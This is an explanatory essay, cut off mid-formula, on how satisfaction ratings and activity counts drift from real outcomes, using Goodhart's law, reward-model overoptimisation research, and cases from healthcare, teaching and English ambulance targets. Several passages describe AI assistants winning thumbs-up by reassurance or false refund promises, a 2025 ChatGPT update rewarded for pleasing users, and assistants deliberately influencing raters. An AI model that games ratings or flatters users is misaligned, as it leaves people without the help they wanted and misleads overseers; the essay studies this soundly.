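# How user ratings and activity counts drift from real outcomes in evaluating AI assistants

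## What a proxy metric is and how it comes apart from the outcome

Anyone who runs an AI assistant, or is choosing between two, wants to know whether it works. That usually depends on what happens after the conversation ends, such as whether a refund arrived or a pupil can now do the algebra unaided. These results, called outcomes, are slow or expensive to observe, so evaluators rely on quick, inexpensive measures such as thumbs-up ratings, satisfaction surveys, head-to-head votes and counts of use. A measure that stands in for an outcome in this way is called a proxy metric.

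Suppose an online shop uses an assistant to handle refund requests. The outcome the shop wants is that customers entitled to a refund under its policy get the right sum and the rest are refused. To check one case, a member of staff has to reopen the file some weeks later, compare the order with the policy and look for the payment. Two other measures are easier to collect. A satisfaction rating is the customer's stated approval of the service, here a thumbs up or down at the end of the chat. An activity count is a tally of use or throughput, such as the number of refund chats the assistant closes in a day. Both have some connection to the outcome, because people who get their money back are mostly pleased and an assistant that closes no chats isn't issuing refunds. But a customer who is rightly refused may well press thumbs down, and a chat can close because the customer gave up.

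A gap is a mismatch between proxy and outcome at one point in time. If 15 of every 100 customers who press thumbs up never receive their refund, the rating has a gap, and it may have had the same gap since the first day. Drift is a change in the relation between the two, over time or as people pursue the proxy. For example, the 15 might become 30 after a year in which the shop rewrote the assistant's instructions to get more thumbs up. A shop can correct for a gap if it knows how large the gap is and that it is stable. If there is drift, last year's correction is wrong, and the rating can rise while fewer customers receive their refunds.

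In psychological testing, criterion validity is the degree to which a score predicts some result outside the test. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to conversational AI in *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce*. They compare the problem to one in medicine, where some treatments have improved a surrogate endpoint (a laboratory value that stands in for the patient's health) while the patients did worse. They studied a Chinese matchmaking platform whose consultants sell a paid service to the parents of single adults. An LLM judge, which is a language model that scores conversations, marked 60 of the human consultants' conversations on seven qualities, and the researchers compared the marks with payment records. The overall mark had a correlation of 0.27 with sales, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. The correlation was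 0.37 for skill at drawing out what the customer needed, but only 0.02 for memory of what the customer had said earlier. The overall mark predicted sales weakly, partly because it gave weight to qualities that barely correlated with sales.

An earlier pilot of 14 conversations had suggested that higher marks went with fewer sales. The pilot mixed human consultants with an AI agent that had made no sales, and the pattern disappeared in the larger sample, which contained only humans.

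### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The best-known statement about drift came out of monetary policy. Around 1970, Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, helped estimate how much money people in Britain would hold at given levels of income and interest rates. The relation looked stable, and the Bank used it as one argument for dropping direct limits on bank lending and steering by interest rates instead. Within a couple of years, the relation had broken down for broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits. Goodhart noticed that other developed countries were having similar trouble, and that the relation that failed worst was almost always the one for whichever measure of money the central bank had chosen to watch. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975, he wrote in a half-joking footnote that a statistical regularity collapses once a government relies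 on it for control. The wording most people now know, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from a 1997 paper on audit in British universities by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, and it stretches Goodhart's remark a good deal.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on evaluating social programmes, had been making a similar point since about 1969. Under Campbell's law, the more weight a quantitative indicator carries in social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it tends to distort the activity it was meant to track. In one of his examples, when managers at an employment office judged staff by the number of cases they handled, the staff held quick, ineffective interviews. When managers judged them by job placements, they concentrated on the applicants who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed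 help.

Campbell had in mind people who know what a number is for and act accordingly, but Goodhart's law doesn't require that. Goodhart thought much of the British breakdown came from banks offering better interest rates to compete for deposits under the new rules, without anyone falsifying anything. Both situations occur with AI assistants, since a company can deliberately try to raise a rating and a training process can raise it without anyone intending to.

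### Six mechanisms

Neither law gives a mechanism. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, argued that the one name covers several distinct kinds of failure. For user ratings and activity counts, these six account for most of the trouble:

1. The rater cannot see the outcome. A refund customer sees a polite message about money on its way, and not the payment system behind it. Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, a study of AI agents on benchmark tasks in customer service and mathematics tutoring, found that the reliability of a judge depended on the evidence in front of it rather than on how capable the judge was.

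2. The rating comes before the outcome. The thumbs appear when the chat closes, and the money arrives, or fails to, a week later. For advice or teaching the wait can be months.

3. Selective response means that the people who leave a rating differ from those who do not. If customers who lose patience close the window without rating, the average covers mainly the ones who stayed, and it flatters the service.

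4. Scale shift means that the same score comes to stand for a different level of quality. Customers who have grown used to instant answers may give four stars to what once earned five, or habit may carry everyone towards five whatever happened. Either way a 4.6 this year need not mean what a 4.6 meant three years ago.

5. Optimisation pressure is how strongly people or a training process push to raise the proxy. The shop may keep whichever version wins an A/B test (an experiment that gives randomly chosen users different versions), or use the thumbs as a reward signal, the score that training pushes a model to raise. The harder the push, the more it finds ways to win thumbs that have nothing to do with refunds, as OpenAI learned from a ChatGPT update in April 2025.

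6. Staff reclassify cases so that the count improves. An unresolved refund becomes "customer did not reply", and the share of resolved chats goes up with no change for the customer. Campbell's example came from police departments under pressure over the share of crimes they solved, where a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other burglaries, probably including some he had not committed.

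Optimisation pressure and reclassification require a person or training process to target the metric, but the other four can operate even where nobody looks at the ratings.

### Two assistants

Suppose the shop tries two assistants on 1,000 conversations each and then does what shops seldom do, and checks every case.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 700 | 600 |
| Satisfied users whose problem A or B solved | 560 (80% of 700) | 510 (85% of 600) |
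| Satisfied users whose problem remained | 120 (40% of 300) | 280 (70% of 400) |
| All satisfied users | 680 | 790 |
| Satisfied-but-failed rate | 120 of 680, or 18% | 280 of 790, or 35% |

B's satisfaction rate is eleven percentage points higher, but it solves 100 fewer problems. A shop that had only the ratings would switch to B and record an improvement. The satisfied-but-failed rate is the share of conversations with a satisfied user in which the task failed. It measures the failures that the ratings miss, but the shop can compute it only because it checked the outcomes.

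The rating correlates with solved problems within each assistant but fails as a comparison between them. With both A and B, users whose problem was solved are happier than users whose problem was not, so an analyst who looked at either assistant alone might judge the rating fit for use. The comparison fails because the assistants satisfy different shares of the users they did not help. If B satisfied only 40% of its unsolved users, as A does, its total would be 670 and A would win narrowly, but B comes out ahead at any share above 42.5%.

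At B's satisfaction rates, an assistant that solved no problems would still satisfy 700 of 1,000 users, more than A does. A team trying to raise B's score would also gain little by solving more problems. Solving another 100 would add only 15 satisfied users, because 70 of those 100 people would have been satisfied anyway. At A's rates, it would add 40.

A satisfied-but-failed rate also needs a baseline, and Bodhwani and colleagues use the failure rate over all conversations. A fails 30% of its users overall and 18% of its satisfied users, so a thumbs up for A is decent evidence that the problem is gone. B fails 40% of its users overall and 35% of its satisfied users, so a thumbs up for B is hardly any evidence of that.

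### How much of an apparent gain is real

The shop will rarely have just two assistants. More often it has dozens of versions of one, with small changes to the wording or the model, and it keeps the version with the best score. The simplest model of that choice takes the proxy score P of each version to be its true outcome U plus an error E:

$$P = U + E$$

U and E are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) centred on zero. A version with a U of zero makes an average number of correct refunds, and one with a positive U makes more. If a version scores p, what outcome should the shop expect?

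For normal variables the best guess is a straight line through zero, with a slope equal to the covariance of U and P divided by the variance of P. Variance measures how widely a quantity spreads, covariance how far two quantities move together. Since E is unrelated to U, the covariance of U with U + E is just var(U), and the variance of P is var(U) + var(E). Hence:

$$\text{expected } U \text{ given } P = p \;\;=\;\; p \times \frac{\mathrm{var}(U)}{\mathrm{var}(U)+\mathrm{var}(E)}$$

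If the outcome and the error have equal variances, the fraction is one half, so a version that scores ten points above average on the proxy is expected to be five points above average on the outcome. If the error's variance is three times the outcome's, the expected advantage is 2.5 points. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove a slightly more general form of this result and interpret it to mean that selection acts partly on the outcome and partly on the noise, in proportion to their variances.

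The table applies the formula to a shop that picks the top scorer from a growing number of versions. The variances are equal, and the unit is U's standard deviation, its typical distance from the average.

| Versions tried | Winner's expected proxy score | Winner's expected outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

The shortfall doubles from the top row to the bottom, so a manager who took the scores at face value would be more disappointed each time, even though the outcome keeps rising. A single choice can still go wrong. With equal variances, the higher-scoring of two random versions is the worse one a quarter of the time, so the shop could meet a pair like A and B by bad luck. On average, though, choosing by the proxy gives better outcomes than choosing at random, and selecting more strongly improves them further.

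Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect regressional Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that reason about a world they are part of, illustrates it with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Height correlates with ability, so the team does better than it would by picking at random, but it will not get the best players. The paper treats this as the easiest form of the problem to overcome, because Bayes' theorem supplies the correction, which is to shrink every apparent gain by the fraction. That requires knowing the fraction, which cannot be determined from ratings alone.

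### What has to be added for the outcome to fall

If this kind of noise were the only difference between the proxy and the true score, the true score would have to rise whenever the proxy rose. Gao and colleagues make this point because the true score rose for a while and then fell in their own experiments with models of the GPT-3 generation. At least one assumption behind the noise-only explanation must therefore be false.

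How far a rating drifts from the outcome can depend on whether its errors follow a normal distribution, in which very large errors are rare. Suppose instead that most changes to the refund assistant shift its rating slightly, but a rare one shifts it hugely for a reason unrelated to refunds, such as a new layout that hides the thumbs-down button. Such a distribution is called heavy-tailed. Moderate ratings still help predict how well a version handles refunds, but the highest-rated versions are there because of the layout, so their expected outcome falls back towards the average. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same model, in which the proxy is the outcome plus an error. It shows that normal errors produce only a very weak Goodhart effect. When the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the outcome's, proxy and outcome become negatively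 correlated among the top scores, so the higher of two very high scores tends to belong to the worse version.

The assumption of independence may also fail, since whatever inflates a rating could easily be related to how well the assistant does its job. If U and E are jointly normal but correlated, the fraction becomes (var(U) + cov(U,E)) / var(P), but the line remains straight, so a proxy that is useful at ordinary scores is still somewhat useful at extreme ones. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for light-tailed distributions in general, and gives an example with a heavy-tailed error in which pursuing the proxy too far lowers the outcome.

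The relationship between proxy and outcome can also change at extreme values. Gao and colleagues imagine training data in which longer answers are always better. A reward model learns to predict human preferences, and the assistant is then trained to raise the reward model's score. Trained on this data, the reward model would score longer answers higher without limit, and optimisation would make the assistant's answers so long that extra length no longer improved them. This is extremal Goodhart, which Gao and colleagues hold mainly responsible for the fall in their true scores. *Embedded Agency* notes that it is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because the change in behaviour is sharp and lies outside the range anyone has observed, so a shrinking factor from the old range won't correct for it.

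Finally, a change that raises the proxy may also remove something the outcome depends on. If the shop turned A into B by instructing the assistant to spend fewer turns checking orders and more reassuring customers, the same change raised satisfaction and led to 100 fewer refunds. The relation between ratings and refunds in past versions would not have predicted this, because none of those versions made that trade. An assistant capable of deliberately influencing its raters would be an even harder case. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and advised caution in extending their results to stronger ones.

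To save the cost of human labels, their experiments used a large reward model as the ground truth and measured how far smaller models diverged from it. As they acknowledge, this leaves out another source of divergence, which matters a great deal for user ratings. Real labellers may themselves prefer answers that only appear to do what they wanted. The refund customer does this when she presses thumbs up at a false promise of payment, and a reward model that predicted her rating perfectly would reproduce her mistake.

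## Patient satisfaction surveys and student ratings of teachers

Hospitals and universities were collecting satisfaction ratings decades before AI assistants had thumbs-up buttons. They also record what happens afterwards, such as deaths, prescriptions and marks in later courses, and researchers have compared the ratings with those records. Patients and students are in much the same position as the refund customer. A patient can tell whether the doctor listened, but often not whether the prescription was right. A student rates a calculus course before finding out whether it prepared her for the next one.

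### Satisfaction, spending and mortality

*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) reported that the most satisfied American patients were the most likely to die. The researchers used a government survey in which a nationally representative sample was interviewed over two years, and studied the 51,946 adults who had seen a doctor at least once in the first year. Four of the five satisfaction questions were about communication: how often doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time. The fifth was an overall rating of their health care from 0 to 10. The researchers averaged each person's answers and sorted people into quarters by their average.

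In the second year, the most satisfied quarter of patients spent 8.8% more on health care than the least satisfied quarter and 9.1% more on prescription drugs. Their odds of a hospital admission were 12% higher. Death records covered 36,428 of these people, of whom 1,396 died over an average follow-up of 3.9 years. The risk of death was 26% higher in the most satisfied quarter than in the least satisfied, with a 95% confidence interval from 5% to 53%. In the two middle quarters it was 8% and 2% higher than in the least satisfied, and neither difference was statistically significant, so the risk did not rise steadily with satisfaction.

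Fenton and colleagues suggest that doctors agree to patients' requests for tests and treatments of little benefit, which pleases the patients but sometimes harms them. They cite earlier work in which doctors whose pay depended more on patient satisfaction were more likely to order advanced scans for acute low back pain.

Illness could also produce this pattern. Someone with a serious disease may get more of the doctor's time, be grateful for it, cost more and die sooner, however good the care is. The researchers adjusted for age, income, insurance, smoking, chronic diseases, self-rated health and the previous year's use of care, but these adjustments only account for illness the survey recorded. However, the most satisfied patients reported better health than the least satisfied, and their excess risk of death rose to 44% when the researchers left out people with poor self-rated health and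 three or more chronic diseases.

In *Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient‐Reported Care Experiences and Mortality*, Xu and colleagues returned to the same survey and separated deaths that medical care can prevent from deaths that it can't. Higher ratings were associated with more unpreventable deaths, but had no significant link with preventable ones. Of the five survey questions, only the one about time spent with the patient was significantly associated with mortality, which is roughly what we would expect if doctors spend longer with people who are dying. This doesn't rule out harm from overtreatment, since a needless operation can kill a patient whose disease was incurable anyway. But Xu and colleagues also found that more than half of respondents moved to a different quarter of the ratings within a year, so a single year's score is a poor guide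 to the care somebody received over the next four years.

*Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings* also gives evidence against the middle step of Fenton's explanation, that unnecessary care pleases patients. It compared groups of patients under different primary care doctors. Groups that received more low-value care (services with little or no benefit) did not give better ratings. The only notable difference was that they complained more about appointments running late. This study is correlational too, but it looked for unnecessary care directly, whereas Fenton and colleagues inferred it from spending.

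The association with spending has held up better. *Patient-Reported Outcomes and Total Health Care Expenditure in Prediction of Patient Satisfaction* used 2010–2011 data on 10,157 adults and again found that higher spending went with higher satisfaction, though so did better physical and mental health. Fenton's mortality result is at most evidence of a gap between satisfaction and outcomes, probably a smaller one than 26% suggests. It isn't evidence of drift, because the study estimated the relation only once.

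### Antibiotics and five-star ratings

Antibiotic prescribing is a clearer test of whether patient satisfaction reflects the quality of care. Viruses cause most coughs and colds, and antibiotics don't work against viruses, so a doctor who often prescribes antibiotics for colds is giving worse care, whatever the patients think.

*Antibiotic prescribing and patient satisfaction in primary care* (Ashworth, White and colleagues) combined 982,999 responses to England's 2012 national patient survey with prescribing records from 7,800 general practices. Practices that prescribed more antibiotics scored higher on all eight survey questions studied, six about the doctor and two about overall satisfaction. Antibiotic volume predicted overall satisfaction better than any of the 12 other prescribing measures tested. The association was modest, with an estimated drop of 1% to 2% in satisfaction scores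 if a practice halved its antibiotic volume. But practices' scores lie close together, so even a cut of a quarter could move a practice down three to six places out of a hundred in the national ranking.

This gap is between practices, so the data can't show whether the patients who got antibiotics gave the higher scores. *Association Between Antibiotic Prescribing for Respiratory Tract Infections and Patient Satisfaction* (Martinez, Rood and colleagues, 2018) used data on individual visits from an American telemedicine service where patients gave their doctor up to five stars. There were 8,437 visits with 85 doctors, according to the trade site HealthExec, and two thirds of the visits ended in an antibiotic prescription.

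Kambam, Salehian and colleagues (2024), in *Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice*, repeated the analysis at a service that trains its clinicians to avoid unneeded antibiotics and to explain why. They examined 47,695 rated visits for bronchitis and upper respiratory infections, conditions for which they say antibiotics are never indicated.

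| | Martinez and colleagues, 2013–2016 | Kambam and colleagues, 2021–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Visits ending in an antibiotic | 66.1% | 14.8% |
| Five stars after an antibiotic | 90.9% | 97.7% |
| Five stars after another medicine | 86% | 95.6% |
| Five stars after no prescription | 72.5% | 92.4% |

The gap in five-star ratings between patients who got an antibiotic and patients who got no prescription shrank from 18 percentage points in the first study to 5 in the second. Kambam and colleagues think the training may have helped, and they doubt that a difference this small means much. But the gap shrank partly because nearly everyone gave five stars. In both studies, patients who got no prescription were about three times as likely to give fewer than five stars as patients who got an antibiotic. If a service ranks its doctors by stars when 95% of visits earn the maximum, the order depends on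 the few unhappy patients, and a doctor who refuses antibiotics will have more of them. Still, the second service kept very high ratings while prescribing far fewer antibiotics, so a service can get good ratings without prescribing badly.

In Kambam's data, patients who received no prescription were also a little less likely to rate their visit, which could hide some of the dissatisfaction. Visits without a prescription made up 23% of rated visits and 27.5% of unrated ones.

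Patients' hopes for an antibiotic seem to explain their dissatisfaction better than their expectations do. *Are Patient Views about Antibiotics Related to Clinician Perceptions, Management and Outcome?*, a study of adults with acute cough in several countries, found that 95% of patients were satisfied. Going without an antibiotic lowered satisfaction only among those who had hoped for one. Their doctors were hardly better than chance at telling which patients were dissatisfied. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics to keep patients happy will therefore often prescribe them to patients who would have been happy without them.

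Trials provide little evidence on whether the prescription itself causes the higher rating. *Systematic review of patient-oriented interventions to reduce unnecessary use of antibiotics* covers several studies of delayed prescriptions, where patients wait to see whether the illness clears up before taking the antibiotic. Satisfaction was lower in two British studies, significantly so in one, slightly higher in a New Zealand study, and no different in a Spanish study.

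None of these antibiotic studies followed the same doctors as the stakes attached to their ratings rose. They show gaps of different sizes in different services, which is a weaker finding than drift. They do show how drift could arise, since a doctor under pressure to raise a score can do it quickly by prescribing unnecessary antibiotics, which is bad for patients.

### The pain questions in the American hospital survey

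American hospitals had money tied to their scores on HCAHPS (the Hospital Consumer Assessment of Healthcare Providers and Systems), a national survey of patients after they leave hospital. Its pain questions came out of a campaign against the undertreatment of pain. *Perioperative Pain Management and Opioid Stewardship*, a guide for surgical teams, describes how the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, introduced pain standards in 2001. Pain became a "fifth vital sign" beside pulse and blood pressure, and the standards rested partly on a mistaken view of how addictive opioids are.

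Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people, began adjusting hospital payments based on performance. By fiscal 2014, the HCAHPS patient survey made up 30% of a hospital's performance score (Hays, 2016). Patients reported how often their pain was well controlled and how often staff did everything they could to help with it. Doctors worried that the easiest way to get patients to answer "always" was to prescribe more opioids.

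Little of a hospital's payment depended on its pain score. Pain was one of eight parts of the survey, so it accounted for roughly 4% of the performance score, and the programme put only 1.25% of basic inpatient payments at stake that year. An official called the effect on total payment negligible in a question session published by the Quality Reporting Center (2016), which supports Medicare's hospital reporting programme. But a doctor might feel more pressure than those amounts would suggest. The Society of Hospital Medicine (SHM) told Medicare's administrators that many hospitals had tied HCAHPS scores to individual or group bonuses for physicians, which was never the survey's purpose.

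In 2016, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) decided to remove the survey's pain questions from its hospital payment formula. The stated aim was to remove any financial pressure clinicians might feel to overprescribe, according to ASA's *CMS Removes Pain Management Questions from HCAHPS Survey* (2016). The U.S. Pain Foundation, which criticised the decision, pointed out that CMS had also said publicly that there was "no empirical evidence of this effect". The survey still covered pain, but the new questions were about how often staff had talked with patients about their pain and how to treat it.

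In 2018, CMS proposed dropping those questions as well, out of an "abundance of caution", according to Fierce Healthcare's *CMS proposes nixing pain-management questions from HCAHPS in response to opioid epidemic*. That autumn, Congress passed an opioid law that barred Medicare's hospital comparison site from using answers collected in 2018 or 2019, as HFMA's *HCAHPS Changes Coming in Opioid Bill* (2018) reported. CMS removed the questions for patients discharged from October 2019 onward. It reasoned that even questions about conversations could push staff to prescribe more opioids to get a better score.

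The best direct test found no sign that the pain questions increased prescribing. Jay Lee and colleagues at the University of Michigan studied insurance claims for more than 31,000 patients who had surgery at 47 Michigan hospitals between 2012 and 2014. They measured the opioids that patients collected in the 30 days after discharge (HealthExec, *Prescribing more opioids won’t affect HCAHPS scores*). Hospitals whose patients collected more opioids got no better pain scores, with or without adjustment for the patients' other illnesses and earlier opioid use (ECRI, 2017). In a much smaller study, *Institutional Reductions in Opioid Prescribing Following Hip Arthroscopy*, surgeons cut the average opioid prescription by 56.5%. Patients' ratings of pain control on a different survey were 4.78 out of 5 before the change and 4.76 after it, but the second group had only 25 patients.

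Extra opioids at discharge don't seem to have raised satisfaction scores. Doctors who believed otherwise may still have prescribed them, and the Michigan data exclude drugs given on the ward. National trends don't resolve the question either, because American opioid prescribing had been falling since about 2012, before CMS changed anything.

One finding suggests that payment moved the score. Liu, Gauri and Jindal, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How well did Medicare pay-for-performance work?* (2021), combined six data sources, matched comparable groups and looked at how their scores changed once payment began. Pain management was the only measure that improved. Staff may have found ways to please patients about pain without treating it better, which would be drift, or patients may equally have been in less pain, which is what Medicare was paying for. Distinguishing the two would require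 a record of pain or opioid harm alongside the scores. Without one, HCAHPS is a plausible but undemonstrated case of drift. CMS responded to the risk by taking the reward off the suspect metric, which is one of the remedies for drift, before anyone had established that drift had occurred.

### Studies in which better-rated care is better care

Most of the wider literature supports patient ratings. *Examining the Role of Patient Experience Surveys in Measuring Health Care Quality* (Anhang Price, Elliott and colleagues, 2014) reviewed studies that compared patients' experiences with other measures of quality. Better experiences were associated with closer adherence to recommended prevention and treatment, better clinical outcomes and safer hospital care. Several of the reviewers, including Hays, work on these surveys and so have a stake in the findings, but other reviewers have reached similar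 conclusions.

Doyle and colleagues reviewed 55 studies. *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings* reports that 77% of the results linked satisfaction to better care, 22% showed no association and under 1% linked it to worse care. These percentages must refer to individual comparisons, because 1% of 55 studies is less than one study. The tally doesn't show how strong the associations were, and studies that find nothing are less likely to be published. Still, if satisfaction usually went with worse care, negative results should be much more common. The primer also cites work linking higher satisfaction to fewer readmissions, and other researchers have linked better-rated care to survival after a heart attack.

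The survey questions partly explain how this can be true even though patients reward unnecessary antibiotics. Much of HCAHPS concerns events that patients are well placed to report, such as whether nurses explained things clearly or whether anyone told them what to do at home. Clear communication is part of good care and plausibly improves the rest of it, since patients who understand their medicines are more likely to take them properly. By contrast, a single star rating after a ten-minute video call about a cough mixes the quality of the explanation with whether the patient got the drug. The original HCAHPS pain questions fell between the two, because the phrase "everything they could" invited patients to judge what staff were willing to give them.

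Asking patients about communication only partly solves the problem, because patients who get the prescription they wanted may well remember the doctor as a better listener. Four of the five questions in Fenton's study were about communication, and that study produced the most alarming result. In England, scores on all six questions about the doctor rose with the volume of antibiotics prescribed.

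The findings also differ because researchers compared different things. Fenton and colleagues compared individual patients, who differ in temperament and in how ill they are. Much of the favourable evidence comes from comparisons of hospitals, where differences between patients partly average out and differences in nursing and organisation are easier to see. Ratings can therefore be a reasonable guide to which hospitals are better run even if they are a poor guide to which patients will live longer.

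Some of the favourable association probably arises because outcomes affect ratings. A patient who picks up an infection on the ward, for example, has good reason to rate the hospital lower. The rating is still useful to someone choosing a hospital, because it carries information about infections. But when managers try to raise the rating, friendlier explanations can lift it while the infections continue. These studies are evidence that the gap between ratings and outcomes is often modest under ordinary conditions, but they don't show that the relation would survive strong pressure to optimise ratings.

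### Student ratings and the next course

Most universities give students some choice of teacher, which makes it hard to compare teachers by their students' results or ratings. If abler students choose one professor's class, their results make her teaching look better than it is, and if they were keen to take the class, their ratings do too. Randomly assigning students addresses this problem because the classes then start out with similar ability and enthusiasm on average. Professors who set and mark their own exams can also raise grades without teaching students more, a problem that common exams address.

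In *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (2010), Scott Carrell and James West studied more than 10,000 students at the US Air Force Academy, which had randomly assigned them to professors in its compulsory courses. Everyone in a course followed the same syllabus and sat the same exams. The students then had to take follow-on courses, so those who had struggled with calculus couldn't avoid the mathematics, science and engineering that built on it. Carrell and West could therefore estimate how each professor of an introductory course affected students' performance in that course and in the later ones.

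Professors whose students did better than expected in introductory calculus tended to have students who did worse than expected in later courses. Students of less experienced professors without doctorates did best in the introductory course, while students of more experienced and better-qualified professors did best later. Student ratings rose with current grades but were negatively related to achievement in later courses. Carrell and West suggest that inexperienced teachers may keep closely to the material on the exam, while experienced ones teach a broader understanding that helps students in later courses.

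The differences between professors were small. A professor one standard deviation better at raising current grades lifted them by about 0.05 of a standard deviation. Military cadets in technical courses are also an unusual group. But Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2014) used random assignment at Bocconi University in Milan and also found that teachers who did more for later performance got lower ratings. Students there gave worse ratings when the weather was bad, too. Both studies show a severe gap between ratings and later performance, since a dean who promoted the top-rated teachers would on average promote those who did less for their students' later work. Neither study follows this relation over time, so neither shows drift. Learners who rate an AI tutor at the end of a session likewise can't yet know how much it will help them in later courses.

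The older evidence for student ratings comes from multisection studies. Several teachers take separate groups through the same course, all the groups sit a common exam, and the researcher checks whether the groups that rated their teacher highly also did well. In 1981, Peter Cohen pooled 68 such courses and found an average correlation of 0.43, which became a standard defence of ratings. In a 2017 meta-analysis, Bob Uttl, Carmela White and Daniela Wong Gonzalez reanalysed this literature and found that the large correlations came from small studies. With only ten groups, chance alone produces a correlation stronger than 0.33, positive or negative, about a third of the time, and journals are more likely to publish strong correlations. The large studies showed little or no correlation, and the updated pool of all the studies showed no significant correlation.

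Uttl and colleagues lowered the estimated correlation between ratings and learning from 0.43 to almost nothing. The earlier estimate had probably been too high from the start, so the relation itself need not have changed. Their result shows a gap between ratings and learning, not necessarily drift over time.

The main objection to relying on multisection studies predates their paper. Herbert Marsh, an educational psychologist who spent decades developing student rating forms, had long argued that these studies are a poor test of ratings, because teachers working from one syllabus towards one exam may differ little in how much their students learn. He also held that a single overall score blurs together several dimensions of teaching, such as organisation, enthusiasm and rapport. His objection is fair, and a null result in such courses doesn't prove that ratings are useless in a seminar. But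 it doesn't support the 0.43 correlation, which came from the same design. The Air Force results raise a problem for both sides, because multisection studies use the current exam as their outcome. At the academy, higher ratings went with higher current grades but worse results in later courses.

Justin Esarey and Natalie Valdes (2020) simulated a university where student ratings were reliable, unbiased and moderately correlated with teaching quality. These assumptions are about as favourable to ratings as the literature supports. Even so, more than a quarter of the teachers whose ratings put them in the bottom fifth were better than the median teacher.

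## Answered calls and response times in public services

Public services also rely on activity counts, such as how many calls they answer or how many ambulances arrive on time. Someone, often an employee of the organisation being assessed, decides when the clock starts, which cases to count and what qualifies as an answer. The counts still look harder to dispute than star ratings because they don't record anyone's opinion.

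### Ambulance and emergency department targets in England

In 2001, England's Department of Health began publishing annual star ratings for National Health Service (NHS) organisations. The ratings combined a few key targets with a wider set of indicators, and managers who did badly risked being publicly shamed and dismissed. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) used audits, inspections and surveys to check whether the improvements that followed were real.

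One target was for ambulances to reach 75% of category A calls, the immediately life-threatening ones, within eight minutes. The target had existed since 1996, but in 1999–2000 some ambulance services managed only 40%. It became a key target for the star ratings in 2002–03, and by the end of that year the worst service reported nearly 70%.

A chart of ambulance arrivals by response time in minutes should show an uneven decline as the times get longer. Some services instead had a spike at eight minutes and very few arrivals just after it. The health inspectorate found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes.

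Suppose an ambulance service takes 1,000 category A calls and reaches 680 within eight minutes, 90 between eight and nine minutes, and 230 later. At 68%, it misses the target. If someone records 70 of the 90 as arrivals within eight minutes, the service reports 75%, although no ambulance arrived any sooner. A chart of arrivals by minute would show the effect of the false records. If 100 ambulances really arrived between seven and eight minutes, the chart would show 170 in that minute and 20 in the next.

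The service could also reach 75% by regrading 94 of the late calls as less urgent. Those calls leave the denominator, and 680 out of 906 is 75%. Regrading produces no spike, so an inspector would have to look at how the service grades its calls. In England, the share of emergency calls in category A ranged from under 10% in some services to over 50% in others. Bevan and Hood report that quirks in the grading rules sometimes gave patients in urgent need a lower priority than less serious cases, but they don't claim that services regraded calls to hit the target. Critics alleged that some services had moved ambulance depots from the countryside into towns. Such a move puts more calls within eight minutes without any false records, but leaves rural patients waiting longer.

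Hospital emergency departments had a four-hour limit on patients' stays. In 2002, 23% of patients stayed longer, but by April to June 2004 only 5.3% did, even though more people were using the departments. Bevan and Hood cite a study that found a peak in waiting times at four hours, much less dramatic than the ambulance spike. This peak is harder to interpret because false entries would produce it, but so would staff who met the target by hurrying to deal with patients after three hours and fifty minutes.

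Doctors told the British Medical Association that hospitals had brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring performance. Some hospitals also made patients wait in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Those ambulances couldn't go to other emergencies, so meeting the hospital target this way may have delayed help for the patients the ambulance target was meant to protect.

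Patient surveys provide a check on the official emergency department figures. In 2002–03, 139 of 158 hospital trusts officially dealt with 90% of patients within four hours, but only 69% of surveyed patients said they had been seen that quickly. Two years later, the official figure was 96% and the survey figure was 77%. The two official figures aren't quite comparable, but the eight-point rise in the survey figure is good evidence of a real gain. The gap between the official and survey figures was about 20 points in both years.

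Waits for planned hospital admission improved too. In March 2003, virtually no patient on an English waiting list had waited more than a year, compared with 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which used star ratings. Auditors spot-checked 41 English trusts and found deliberate misreporting at three, so false records alone probably don't explain such a large difference.

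One major hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. The count was accurate, and new patients were seen sooner. But the hospital's own incident forms recorded that 25 patients already under treatment lost their sight over two years because of the cancellations and delays, and the true number was probably higher.

Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody knows how much of the reported improvement was genuine, because nobody systematically audited the data. They think the star ratings increased the share of organisations that gamed their figures, which would mean the figures drifted from actual performance. This likely happened with ambulance response times, but there is no audit from before 2002 to compare against.

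### The IRS and its Level of Service

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects American federal taxes, receives about 100 million calls a year, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024), an independent office within the IRS that reports to Congress on taxpayers' problems. For over two decades, the IRS has judged its telephone service mainly by a percentage called the Level of Service:

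$$\text{Level of Service} = \frac{\text{calls answered by employees on Accounts Management lines}}{\text{calls routed to employees on Accounts Management lines}}$$

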